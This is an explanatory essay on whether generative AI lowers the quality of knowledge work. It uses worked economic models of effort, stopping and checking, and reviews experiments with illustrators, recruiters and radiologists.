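# Does generative AI lower the quality of knowledge work? Effort, minimum acceptable output and how quality is measured

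## What it means to say that quality falls

Many office workers now use generative AI for routine writing. For example, an analyst might once have spent three hours on a weekly sales report, pulling the figures, looking into anything odd and writing two pages for the regional managers. Now she gives the figures to an AI system, reads the draft once and sends it after ten minutes. People who say that this kind of change lowers the quality of work may mean that her report contains more mistakes, that she has stopped paying attention, that the managers now receive more poor reports than good ones, or that the company as a whole gets less out of all this writing and reading. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

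### Quality, effort and the acceptance standard

Quality here means how well a piece of work serves its purpose, including features that a quick reading does not reveal. A sales report, for example, helps managers decide what to stock. A manager can see at a glance whether the prose is clear and the tables line up, but not whether the analyst noticed that sales in one region fell because of a late delivery. If the report misses this, the manager may cut an order he should have kept. Effort means the time and attention a person puts into the work, which readers who see only the finished report have to guess.

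The acceptance standard is the lowest quality that a manager, client, reviewer or buyer will accept. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models meet it. The researchers gave realistic examples of more than 6,000 workplace tasks to a pool of 41 models and asked people with experience of each job to score the answers from 1 to 9, as a hypothetical manager would see them. A 7 meant that the answer met the minimum and could be used without edits, an 8 that it matched the work of an average employee, and a 9 that it was better. Sixty percent of the answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9, so the share that passes depends on where the manager sets the standard. Only about one answer in ten scored exactly 7, so most of the passing answers were, in the raters' view, at least as good as an average worker's.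 But the raters scored the answers in a survey and never had to act on them, so they may have missed hidden faults.

Minimum-quality output is work that just meets the acceptance standard, made with as little effort as that takes. Low effort alone does not make work minimum-quality. An analyst with a good tool may far exceed the standard in ten minutes, while a colleague without one may work all morning and barely meet it. Minimum-quality output also predates AI. Employees wrote poor memos and slide decks long before they had AI to help, as Axios noted in *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, an article on AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves its recipient to supply the substance.

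### Satisficing

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon developed a theory of stopping at "good enough." In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he described a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. To find the best possible rule for accepting, the seller would need to know the chances of every future offer. Simon's seller instead sets a fairly high acceptance price, adjusts it up or down in response to the offers, and sells when one meets it. Simon borrowed the term "aspiration level" from psychology for the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he called this way of choosing satisficing and explained that it lets people decide with incomplete information and a reasonable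 amount of calculation.

The analyst revising her report is in much the same position. She cannot know how much another hour would improve it, so she stops when it seems good enough to her. This need not be laziness, and her aspiration level may be well above what her manager would accept. She produces work of the minimum acceptable quality only if she lowers that level to her manager's standard.

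Under Simon's theory, easier drafts could make work either better or worse. He suggested, as a "vague principle", that aspiration levels rise when people find satisfactory options easily and fall when they have difficulty finding them. An analyst who gets a decent draft within a minute may come to expect more of a report, and so may her manager. But in the same paper, Simon allowed for another response, in which a person who easily finds satisfactory options considers fewer of them. An analyst who responds this way would send the first draft. Only measurement can show which response is more common among people who use AI.

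### Four claims

The words "quality falls" can stand for any of the following:

- The same worker does the same task worse.
- Workers put in less effort, whatever the result.
- The average piece of work in circulation is worse.
- The total value of all work is lower.

Suppose first that the analyst still spends three hours on her report, but uses them to correct an AI draft instead of going through the figures, and so misses the late delivery. Her report is worse, though her effort hasn't dropped. If a less experienced colleague's report improves by as much with the same tool, average quality stays the same, and total quality may too. Worse work and lower effort may well go together, however. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI help sped up professional illustrators' early gains in quality but sharply reduced what further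 work could add. A significant number of the illustrators then chose to give up some final quality to save time.

Effort can also fall without quality falling. If the analyst's old routine consisted mostly of copying numbers from one table to another, her ten-minute report may be as good as the three-hour one. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites experimental evidence that professionals with access to a language model wrote faster and better. People may also do less for reasons other than speed. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports that people find a task less meaningful and put less effort into it when they believe AI did the creative part. Neither finding justifies concluding from a bad document that its author was lazy. De Fine Licht (2026), in *AI Workslop*, a paper on workplace ethics, argues that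 the same fluent but hollow text may come from a free rider who made no effort or from an earnest worker who lacked the time or resources to do better.

Average quality can fall even if nobody's work gets worse. Suppose ten analysts each write a report worth 8 out of 10, and five colleagues who never wrote reports before each use AI to write one worth 5. The average falls from 8 to 7, although the ten analysts work as hard and as well as before. The company also has five more reports, which may be useful.

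The total alone can fall if, for example, three departments each start to write a report on the same sales figures. Every report takes three hours and is as good as the original, but the managers now read three reports to learn what they could have learned from one. The extra writing and reading takes time away from other work, so the company is worse off even though no single report is worse.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, describe a less obvious way for AI to reduce total value, even while it makes work easier for everyone. In their economic model a worker can work hard, which always produces a good result, or do the minimum, which produces one only some of the time. The firm sees the result but cannot write effort into the contract, so it has to pay enough for a good result to make hard work worthwhile. AI makes both hard work and minimal work easier for the worker,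 but it has a larger effect on minimal work.

Suppose a good result is worth 100 to the firm. Hard work always produces one, and minimal effort does so 60% of the time. Before AI, hard work costs the worker the equivalent of 30 (in tiredness, say, or lost leisure) and minimal effort costs 20. If the worker has no better option elsewhere, the firm can pay 30 for a good result, get hard work and keep 70. AI then cuts the worker's costs to 28 and 2. At the old wage, the worker now gains 16 on average from minimal effort, after subtracting those costs, but only 2 from hard work. To get hard work, the firm would have to pay 65 for a good result, and would keep only 35. It does better to pay a flat wage of 2, accept minimal effort and keep 58 on average. The value the firm and worker create together, minus the worker's costs, falls from 70 to 58, although hard work would now create 72.

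This result depends on AI reducing one cost more than the other. If AI had cut both costs by 18, the firm would have kept paying for hard work and the total would have risen to 88. Fahn and colleagues base this assumption of an uneven saving partly on the illustrators' experiment, and it is plausible for many kinds of writing. The model leaves open the empirical question of whether the gap is wide enough in real jobs to change what firms pay for.

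### How researchers look for a change

Calling the analyst's report worse means comparing it with another report. The one she would have written this week without AI is a better comparison than the one she wrote last year. Unlike last year's report, it does not exist, but researchers have several ways to estimate what it would have been like.

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets the tool. With enough participants, the two groups will be much alike in skill, diligence and everything else, so a difference in their work that is too large to be due to chance must come from the tool. But researchers often choose the task, and participants often know they are being studied, so a two-hour exercise may be a poor guide to how people treat a report they write every week.

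Many experiments add blind grading, in which the graders do not know who wrote a piece or whether AI helped. A grader who dislikes AI then has no label to react to, although a familiar style may still reveal that AI helped. Blinding does not make graders more thorough. If they have five minutes for each report, they will reward clear prose and overlook the late delivery, whoever wrote it.

A within-person study compares each person's work with and without the tool, which removes differences in talent between people. But if everyone works without AI in the morning and with it in the afternoon, the researcher cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of practice and fatigue. Researchers usually address this by having half of the participants start with the tool and half without it.

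Companies rarely assign software at random, so studies of real workplaces often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people who adopt a tool with the change among those who don't. Suppose the average grade for adopters' reports rises from 6.0 before adoption to 6.4 after it, while the average for non-adopters rises from 5.0 to 5.6 over the same months. The adopters improved by 0.4 points and the others by 0.6, so the estimated effect of the tool is a loss of 0.2 points, even though the adopters' reports got better. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If the adopters also took on harder reports during those months, the estimate would combine the effect of the harder work with the effect of the tool.

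A randomised experiment with blind grading is a good way to find out whether the same worker does the same task worse with generative AI. To study effort, researchers also need a record of how long people worked or how much they changed the AI's output. An experiment reveals little about the average quality of work in circulation, because the experimenter picks who takes part. To measure that, researchers have to sample what people actually submit or publish. To estimate the total value of that work, they must also count the time and effort readers spend on it.

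### Why results need dates

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems can carry out long projects from a short request. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course from 1941 as a website. It did the research, writing, design and programming, and he found no major errors in work that he thought would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless and the next was childish, and Mollick had to point out both problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. AI's performance on ordinary office work is still uneven. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI on regular tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, such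 as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards Epoch expects of human work. The best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee.

These abilities change within months. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, and human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and on 16.1% by July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Claude Fable 5 achieved the July score, and Anthropic released a later model, Fable 5.2, in November. Mertens and colleagues studied a broader and mostly easier set of tasks. On those that take a person an hour and a half, the best models met the minimum standard about 60%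 of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 typically gave people a chatbot that wrote a passage for them to finish. Where AI made their work worse, the cause may have been errors that newer systems no longer make. A finding that people caught the chatbot's errors may not hold for newer systems either, because people who seldom find a mistake may stop looking for one.

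## When a worker stops improving a draft

The analyst has to decide how much longer to work on the AI draft. Economists usually assume that a worker continues as long as the next gain in quality is worth more to her than the time it takes. To follow that rule, she needs some idea of how much the next few minutes of work would improve the report, whereas Simon's satisficer only has to recognise a report that is good enough.

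The quality curve plots the quality of a piece of work against the time spent on it. Its slope is the return to effort, or the quality gained from one more unit of time. AI can raise the curve, so that the work is better after any given number of minutes, and it can also change the slope. Because the slope determines when the worker stops, a tool that raises the whole curve may still lead to a worse result if it also flattens the curve so much that she stops far sooner.

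### A worked example

Suppose a point of quality is worth 1 to the analyst and a minute of her time costs her 0.2, since she has other things to do. She keeps working while a minute adds more than 0.2 points. Without AI, her report starts at 0 and can approach 80 but never quite reach it. Each minute closes about a sixtieth of the remaining distance. After t minutes the quality is

Q = 80(1 − e^(−t/60)),

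where e is a constant of about 2.718. The first minute adds 1.3 points. Once the report reaches 68, it is 12 points below the ceiling, and another minute adds only 12/60, or 0.2. She stops there, after 114 minutes.

If an AI system gives her a draft worth 50, and the ceiling and the pace stay the same, she again stops 12 points below the ceiling, at 68, but after 55 minutes. The draft saves her the 59 minutes she would have needed to reach 50 on her own and changes nothing else. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) proves a general version of this result for reliable AI that replaces part of a worker's own input. If each unit of effort is equally burdensome but improves the output less than the one before, the worker cuts her effort by exactly as much as the AI contributes, and output stays the same. Once the draft is better than the level at which she would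 have stopped, she does nothing, and output rises.

But the analyst may find an AI draft harder to improve than her own, because she did not choose its structure and has to work out where each claim came from. Suppose that each minute now closes only a ninetieth of the remaining distance. She stops after 46 minutes, at 62. Her report is 6 points worse than without AI, even though the AI curve is above the old one for the first 150 minutes. If she had worked for 114 minutes, as she did without AI, she would have reached 71.

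AI could also raise the ceiling, for example by running comparisons the analyst doesn't know how to run. With a ceiling of 90 and her original pace, she works for 72 minutes and reaches 78.

| | Starting quality | Ceiling | Share of remaining distance closed per minute | Minutes worked | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 80 | 1/60 | 114 | 68 |
| AI draft, same pace | 50 | 80 | 1/60 | 55 | 68 |
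| AI draft, slower refinement | 50 | 80 | 1/90 | 46 | 62 |
| AI draft, higher ceiling | 50 | 90 | 1/60 | 72 | 78 |
| AI draft, higher ceiling and slower refinement | 50 | 90 | 1/90 | 72 | 72 |

For at least the first three hours, a minute spent on any of these AI drafts adds less quality than the same minute would have added without AI. But final quality falls only when refinement is slower and the ceiling is unchanged. Predicting whether quality will fall therefore requires comparing returns at the same quality, not at the same minute. At 68, where the analyst used to stop, another minute still adds 0.2 points if the pace and ceiling are unchanged. If refinement is slower, it adds only 0.13, so she stops before reaching 68. If only the ceiling is higher, it adds 0.37, so she continues past 68.

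With slower refinement, the report is worse but the analyst is better off, ending up with 53 instead of 45 after subtracting the value of her time. Whether the company is better off depends on how much the managers needed those 6 points and on what she does with the hour she saved. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a worker survey, found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time generative AI users said they saved and the change they reported in how much they produced. The survey relies on workers' own estimates of volume, so the saved time may have gone into better work, other tasks or rest.

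The stopping point also depends on how much the worker gains from each point of quality, which may be less than the employer gains. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) uses the same kind of curve for AI agents that receive a share of the result's value and choose how much computation to spend on a task. An agent with a smaller share stops sooner. Likewise, if a point is worth 1 to the company but only 0.5 to the analyst, she stops at 56 with or without the AI draft, and with the draft she gets there in 13 minutes.

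### Getting started, failed drafts and new ideas

The example assumes that every extra minute improves the report at least a little, but some improvements take a good deal of preparation first. Sreenivas and Larson allow for this in an extension of their model, in which an agent has to spend some computation before its accuracy rises above zero. Suppose the analyst has to study the sales figures for 40 minutes before she can improve on anything. Without AI she does so, because otherwise she has no report. With an AI draft that scores 50, studying the figures and then revising for 55 minutes would still bring her to 68. But she values those 95 minutes at 19 points, more than the 18 she would gain, so she sends the draft as it is. Quality drops from 68 to 50, although the ceiling and the pace of revision are unchanged. The need for preparation can therefore lower quality more than slow refinement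 does.

When AI drafts sometimes fail, a more reliable AI can lower average quality. Aouad and colleagues consider a worker who has to decide how much to do before she knows whether the AI's contribution is any good. For example, a job might take 100 minutes, with each minute adding one point of quality and requiring effort equivalent to 0.2 points. The AI either does the whole job or contributes nothing. If it succeeds 70% of the time, the worker's own minutes matter in the other 30% of cases, so each adds 0.3 points on average. That is more than the 0.2 points of effort, so she does the whole job herself, and quality is 100. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time, each of her minutes adds only 0.1 points on average, so she does nothing, and average quality falls to 90.

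This outcome depends on the shape of the curve. On the analyst's smoother curve, average quality would stay at 68 as long as she still did some of the work. The loss also disappears if the worker checks the AI's output and can tell whether it has failed before she decides how much to do.

AI may even lead people to work longer. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) describe work in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* as a series of improvements that ends when the worker fails to find another. In their model, a tool reduces the effort each improvement takes, but they note that total effort could rise if the tool also helped the worker find things to improve. Suppose the analyst has an 80% chance of spotting another improvement each time she looks. She makes four on average, which takes 40 minutes at 10 minutes each. If an AI system halves the time for each improvement but also raises that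 chance to 90% by pointing out weaknesses, she makes nine on average, which takes 45 minutes.

### Paying only for a pass

Many managers do not pay more for each added point of quality. Suppose the analyst's manager accepts any report worth at least 60 points and gives her nothing extra for a better one. If passing is worth her time, she works until the report reaches 60 and then stops. This takes her 83 minutes without AI and 24 minutes with an AI draft worth 50, at the original ceiling and pace. AI cuts her effort by about 70%, and her report is of the same minimum quality either way.

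If the draft is already worth 65, she sends it unchanged. She does no work on the report, yet it is better than the 60-point one the manager got before, so minimum effort need not mean lower quality. If he had paid by the point, she would have spent another 13 minutes on the draft and raised it to 68. Even without AI, paying for a pass instead of by the point lowers quality from 68 to 60 in this example.

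The manager can also raise the standard. With the draft worth 50, the analyst could reach 70 in 66 minutes, less time than she used to spend reaching 60. Simon's account of aspiration levels suggests that managers' expectations might rise as good drafts become easy to get. If they do, workers could do less and still hand in better work.

### Features the manager cannot see

All this assumes that the manager can judge everything that makes a report good. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs where an employer can measure only some of the work. In their model, the more attention a worker gives to one task, the harder it becomes to attend to the rest. If the employer pays for measured results, the worker shifts attention to them from everything else. They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared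 would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, a factory that pays for each item produced may get more items of lower quality.

Sometimes the employer does best to offer no bonus. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all his effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so the builder will still do some work for a fixed price. He also has no reason to favour speed under a fixed price, so he is willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks.

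Before AI, the analyst's manager could reward clear prose and often get sound analysis too, because the analyst had to study the figures to write about them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, paying for a measured task is more worthwhile when doing that task makes the unmeasured one easier. With AI, the analyst can produce clear prose without looking at the figures. If her bonus depends on how the report reads, she may stop as soon as it reads well, and the manager would keep accepting her reports while the analysis in them got worse. But if he pays her a fixed wage and asks her to investigate the figures, she can do that with the time she saves on writing.

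### The illustrators' experiment

Chen and colleagues measured quality curves directly in August and September 2024. They recruited 219 professional and student artists, mainly through Chinese social media and art schools. The artists' average age was 23, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design. Each artist made two illustrations of passages from well-known novels, with a limit of 150 minutes per picture. Nobody had AI for the first one. For the second, the researchers randomly gave 168 artists access to an image generator called Tiamat and half an hour of training, while the other 51 again worked without AI. About a fifth of the artists with access did not use it.

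Every artist received 100 yuan for taking part. For each of the two rounds, the researchers also awarded one prize of 10,000 yuan, two of 5,000 and five of 2,000. The artists recorded themselves working, and 146 of them supplied usable video. The researchers took a snapshot from every 15 minutes of this video. Twelve art professors and industry professionals scored the snapshots and the finished pictures from 0 to 100. At least five of them graded each picture blind.

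Artists who used AI reached an average score of 53 after 15 minutes, a score they had needed 60 minutes to reach without it. Their progress then slowed, and by the 60-minute mark further work brought no measurable improvement. Without AI, they had kept improving until about two hours in. Among those who used the full 150 minutes, scores with and without AI no longer differed significantly.

Access to AI reduced working time by 24 minutes on average. Most artists had worked until close to the time limit on their first picture, but with AI many finished after about an hour. They seem to have followed something like the stopping rule. Artists were more likely to stop if their picture had improved little in the past 15 minutes. For every 10 points less improvement, the chance of stopping was 3 percentage points higher, with or without AI. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI did not change the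 artists' willingness to trade time for quality, and that they stopped sooner because the curve was flatter.

But a flatter curve may be only part of the explanation. According to the same estimates, the AI group's chance of stopping after 15 minutes without improvement was about 10% in the first round and 17% in the second, when they had access to the tool. The difference is imprecisely estimated, but it suggests that artists with AI were quicker to stop even when the return to effort was the same.

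Stopping earlier did not lower the average quality of the finished pictures. Access to AI raised it by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.25). The group with AI also had fewer low scores and more high scores. In *Artists' Dilemma* (2026), an article in the University of Hong Kong's magazine, HKU Bulletin, Jie Gong, one of the researchers, says that generative AI will not help people get the best output and that it "encourages people to settle for 'good enough'". The artists did stop sooner, but the increase in high scores fits poorly with what she says.

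The evidence for a loss of quality comes from individual artists' scores. In the group with access to AI, 36% scored lower on their second picture than on their first, and most of them had also spent less time on it. Chen and colleagues interpret this as artists deliberately giving up quality to save time. But artists' scores vary from picture to picture even without a new tool, so about half of the artists would have scored lower the second time if nothing had changed between the rounds.

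The 36% is not an estimate of how many artists did worse because of AI. Many control artists probably scored lower in the second round too, since their scores in the two rounds were only moderately correlated (0.43). Chen and colleagues do not report how many did. They report only that the combined pattern of changes in time and quality differed between the two groups (p = 0.005), which the shorter working times could explain by themselves.

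#### Prizes and ordinary pay

Few jobs pay as this experiment did. There were eight prizes for 219 pictures, so an artist could gain thousands of yuan by turning a very good picture into one of the best, but nothing by turning a poor one into a decent one. The pictures also didn't have to meet an acceptance standard. An employee on a fixed wage has less to gain from excellent work and might stop even sooner than the artists did. But her manager can send bad work back, and she usually has to stay until the end of the day, so finishing early may only get her another task.

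In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people to write a short story and another 400 to write a product pitch for a camera. They gave a random half of each group an AI assistant. Some participants competed for bonuses that went only to the most original texts, at most the top quarter, while others earned a bonus for any text that passed a quality threshold.

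Among pitch writers with AI, those who only had to pass relied on it more than those competing on originality. In the median pitch, 87% of the short word sequences came from the AI's text in the first group, compared with 67% in the second. The competitors' pitches were also more varied, though somewhat weaker on technical quality, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict when only originality is rewarded. The two schemes differed in how scarce the bonuses were and in what they rewarded, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. But it suggests that employees who only have to meet a standard would hand in more of the AI's work unchanged than artists competing for a prize.

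#### Whether the curve has to flatten

Chen and colleagues call the flattening a "mathematical inevitability" and expect it in AI-assisted knowledge work generally. They argue that if excellence takes as long to reach as it did before, faster progress at the start must leave less to gain later. This is true only if AI changes neither the time excellence takes nor the level people can reach. In the worked example, with a ceiling of 90 instead of 80, the analyst finishes at 78 instead of 68, though her curve is still flatter at each minute than it was without AI. Almost any head start produces this kind of flattening, which does not show that the final result will be worse.

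A fixed end point looks about right for Tiamat in 2024, since the artists who worked for the full 150 minutes did about equally well with and without it. Later tools may be different. When Mollick had Claude Fable 5.2 build his literature website in 2026, he could ask for a whole new version by saying what was wrong with the last one. If revision is that easy, quality may keep rising quickly for longer after the first draft, and people may have more reason to continue.

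### Free-riding in teams

A worker who shares the value of her work with a team has another reason to stop early, because she puts in all of the extra effort but receives only part of the value it adds. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Collaborating with GenAI*, model what happens when such a team gets access to AI. They assume that AI is free to use, that each member receives a fixed share of the value of the team's output regardless of her contribution, and that members consider only their own payoffs when choosing how much effort to put in.

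In their main example, two workers, say a designer and a writer, each receive 30% of the output, and the manager keeps the other 40%. Each worker contributes the square root of her effort, which can range from 0 to 1, and output is eight times the product of the two contributions. The AI doesn't help the designer, but it gives the writer the equivalent of 0.2 units of effort. Without AI, the designer puts in 1 unit of effort and the writer 0.25, and output is 4. With AI, the designer still puts in 1, but the writer puts in none, and output falls to about 3.6.

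This doubles the writer's payoff, net of effort, from 0.53 to 1.07, but lowers the designer's from 0.51 to 0.38 and the manager's from 1.6 to 1.4. Their combined payoff still rises slightly, because the effort the writer saves is worth more than the output the team loses.

In the basic model of Aouad and colleagues, by contrast, a worker cuts her effort only by as much as the AI supplies, so the writer would put in 0.05 and output would stay at 4. She stops altogether in Taitler and Ben-Porat's model because they assume that the first bit of effort is the hardest for her and each further bit is easier. Like the analyst who has to study the figures before she can improve her report, the writer doesn't find it worth starting once she has something usable.

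Taitler and Ben-Porat also prove that an almost useless AI tool can take a worker from full effort to none. Their proof requires a worker for whom, without AI, the reward for any amount of effort exactly offsets the burden. She does not care whether she works, and they assume that she then works as hard as she can, which is best for the team. The slightest help from AI then makes her stop working. Few people are in exactly this position, so the proof describes an extreme possibility, not a likely effect of weak tools. The more realistic danger is that the writer receives only 30% of what she adds. If she received all of it, she would put in full effort with or without AI.

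## How much workers edit and check

A minute of revision usually makes a report a little better. The benefit of checking depends on whether the AI draft contains an error, which an analyst doesn't know when deciding whether to check. Checking a correct draft doesn't improve it, but catching a tenfold overstatement of sales may keep the company from ordering far too much stock.

### The decision to check

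Checking pays when the loss it prevents on average exceeds what it costs:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of checking

Suppose each mistake that reaches the managers costs the company $100. The analyst catches 80% of mistakes when she checks, and a check takes $5 worth of her time. If 20% of the AI's drafts contain a mistake, checking a draft saves $16 on average (0.2 × 0.8 × $100), so she checks every one. She misses a fifth of the mistakes, so 4% of her reports go out with a mistake. The average report costs $4 in mistakes and $5 in checking, or $9 altogether.

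The company then buys a better AI system, which makes a mistake in 5% of drafts. A check would now save $4 on average, less than it costs, so the analyst stops checking. The share of reports that go out with a mistake rises from 4% to 5%, but the total cost per report falls from $9 to $5. If she had kept checking, only 1% would have gone out with a mistake, at a total cost of $6 per report.

The break-even point in this example is an error rate of 6.25%. When the AI's error rate is just above that, the analyst checks and about 1.25% of reports go out wrong. If the rate falls just below it, she stops checking and about 6.25% go out wrong. A small improvement in the AI can therefore make the finished reports much less accurate. The total cost doesn't jump, because at the break-even point a check costs as much as it saves. A better AI never raises the total cost as long as the analyst bears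 the whole loss from a mistake.

Most employees bear only part of the cost of their mistakes. Suppose a mistake costs the analyst $50, in trouble with her manager and time spent on corrections, and costs her colleagues another $50. At an error rate of 10%, a check saves $8 overall but only $4 for her. The check costs her $5, so she skips it, and the total cost is $10 per report instead of $7. With the old system, which got 20% of drafts wrong, a check would have saved her $8, so she would have checked. The total cost would have been $9 per report, so halving the AI's error rate has made the company worse off by $1 per report.

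| AI error rate | Share of the loss the analyst bears | Does she check? | Reports that go out wrong | Total cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All or half | Yes | 4% | $9 |
| 10% | All | Yes | 2% | $7 |
| 10% | Half | No | 10% | $10 |
| 5% | All or half | No | 5% | $5 |

The analyst decides how much to check based on her estimate of the AI's error rate, which may be wrong. Once she stops checking, she sees few of the AI's mistakes, so she may not notice if they become more common after a change in the software or her assignments.

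### The recruiters' experiment

In 2022, before most office workers had used generative AI, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* used an experiment to test whether people pay less attention to their work when AI advice gets better. The paper begins with a model of a recruiter who sees an AI system's assessment of a job candidate and can either follow it or study the application herself. In the model, studying the application takes effort but always reveals the right decision.

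Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort of studying an application subtracts 0.1. If the AI leaves her 85% sure, studying raises her chance of being right by 15 points, so she studies and makes no mistakes. If a more precise AI leaves her 92% sure, studying would add only 8 points, so she follows the AI and is wrong 8% of the time. As with the analyst, her decisions get worse but she is better off, because her benefit after subtracting effort rises from 0.90 to 0.92.

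For simplicity, Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a recruiter who studies an application always judges it correctly, though he notes that real effort improves accuracy without making it perfect. Under this assumption, a useless AI leads to perfect decisions because the recruiter studies every application. A recruiter who underrates the AI also makes better decisions, because she studies more applications and her own judgement is never worse than the AI's.

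Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform at their own hourly rates, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided which candidates to interview based only on their mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a math test, so he knew which decisions were right.

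Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. These systems recommended whether to interview a candidate and did not write anything. The recruiters practised on 12 applications, learning after each whether they had been right, and then assessed the other 32 without feedback. The results cover those 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For recruiters with AI, the table shows the averages for recruiters without AI plus the effects he estimated.

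| | Accuracy of the AI alone | Decisions that followed the AI | Seconds per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. The evidence comes from a measure that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence on a ten-point scale. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on it (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point between the two groups, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52).

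*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) calculates the same accuracy figures of about 72%, 75% and 74%, which agree with Dell'Acqua's tables. Collins notes that recruiters with the better AI could have been right 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation. They overrode it on about 26 of every 100 applications. For their accuracy to be 74%, roughly 18 of those 26 overrides must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. It is hard to describe these recruiters as "falling asleep", because they did worse than their AI by intervening too often or in the wrong places.

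The experiment's results have also been overstated. In a passage from *Co-Intelligence* that Collins quotes, Mollick wrote that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua estimated that the recruiters with high-quality AI did about two points better than those without AI, though this difference could also be due to chance.

Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also notes that the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". They may have reacted to the wording more than to the accuracy.

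The effect on time is the firmer finding. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the weaker AI than with the better one, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have slowed people down. They may have examined the applications more closely or puzzled over recommendations they didn't trust. The experiment does not show that good advice made people work less than they would have without AI. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly between the groups.

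Doctors have also failed to make full use of a good AI. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, describes a study he and his collaborators did of hundreds of professional radiologists. An AI diagnostic tool on its own outperformed about three quarters of them, but radiologists with access to the tool did no better on average than those without it. They gave the tool's assessment too little weight compared with their own. They also overlooked that the tool often relied on information they had already seen, which made its agreement with them weaker confirmation than it seemed.

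Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, but still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy. They estimate that the best arrangement is to let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and give people the rest, and that showing people the AI's predictions for the rest adds almost nothing.

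### Better AI that still sometimes fails

In Aouad and colleagues' model, a worker chooses her effort before she knows whether the AI has failed. They prove that average output can then fall even if the AI becomes more helpful when it works and fails no more often.

Suppose the first minute of work on a job adds about 2 points of quality and each later minute adds slightly less, until after 100 minutes further work adds nothing. After x minutes the quality is

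Q = 2x − x²/100.

A minute of the worker's time is worth 1 point to her, so without AI she works for 50 minutes and reaches a quality of 75. She then gets an AI tool that does the equivalent of 20 minutes' work half the time and nothing the other half. She cuts her own time to 40 minutes because the tool contributes 10 minutes' work on average. The quality is 84 when the tool works, which brings the total to the equivalent of 60 minutes' work, and 64 when it fails and the total is 40. The average quality is 74.

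If an improved tool can do 40 minutes' work, but still works only half the time, she works for 30 minutes herself. Quality is 91 when the tool works and 51 when it fails, an average of 71. Each improvement makes her better off, because the value of the work minus her time rises from 25 to 34 and then to 41. Average quality falls because the minutes she leaves out matter most when the tool fails.

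Whether a better tool lowers average quality depends on how the return to effort declines. In the example, the return to each extra minute falls by a growing percentage. If the percentage stays the same, as on the analyst's quality curve, a better tool does not lower average quality, and if it shrinks, average quality rises. Aouad and colleagues find that the functions economists use to describe production include some where average quality would fall and some where it would not, so someone would have to measure the curve for a particular job to know which applies.

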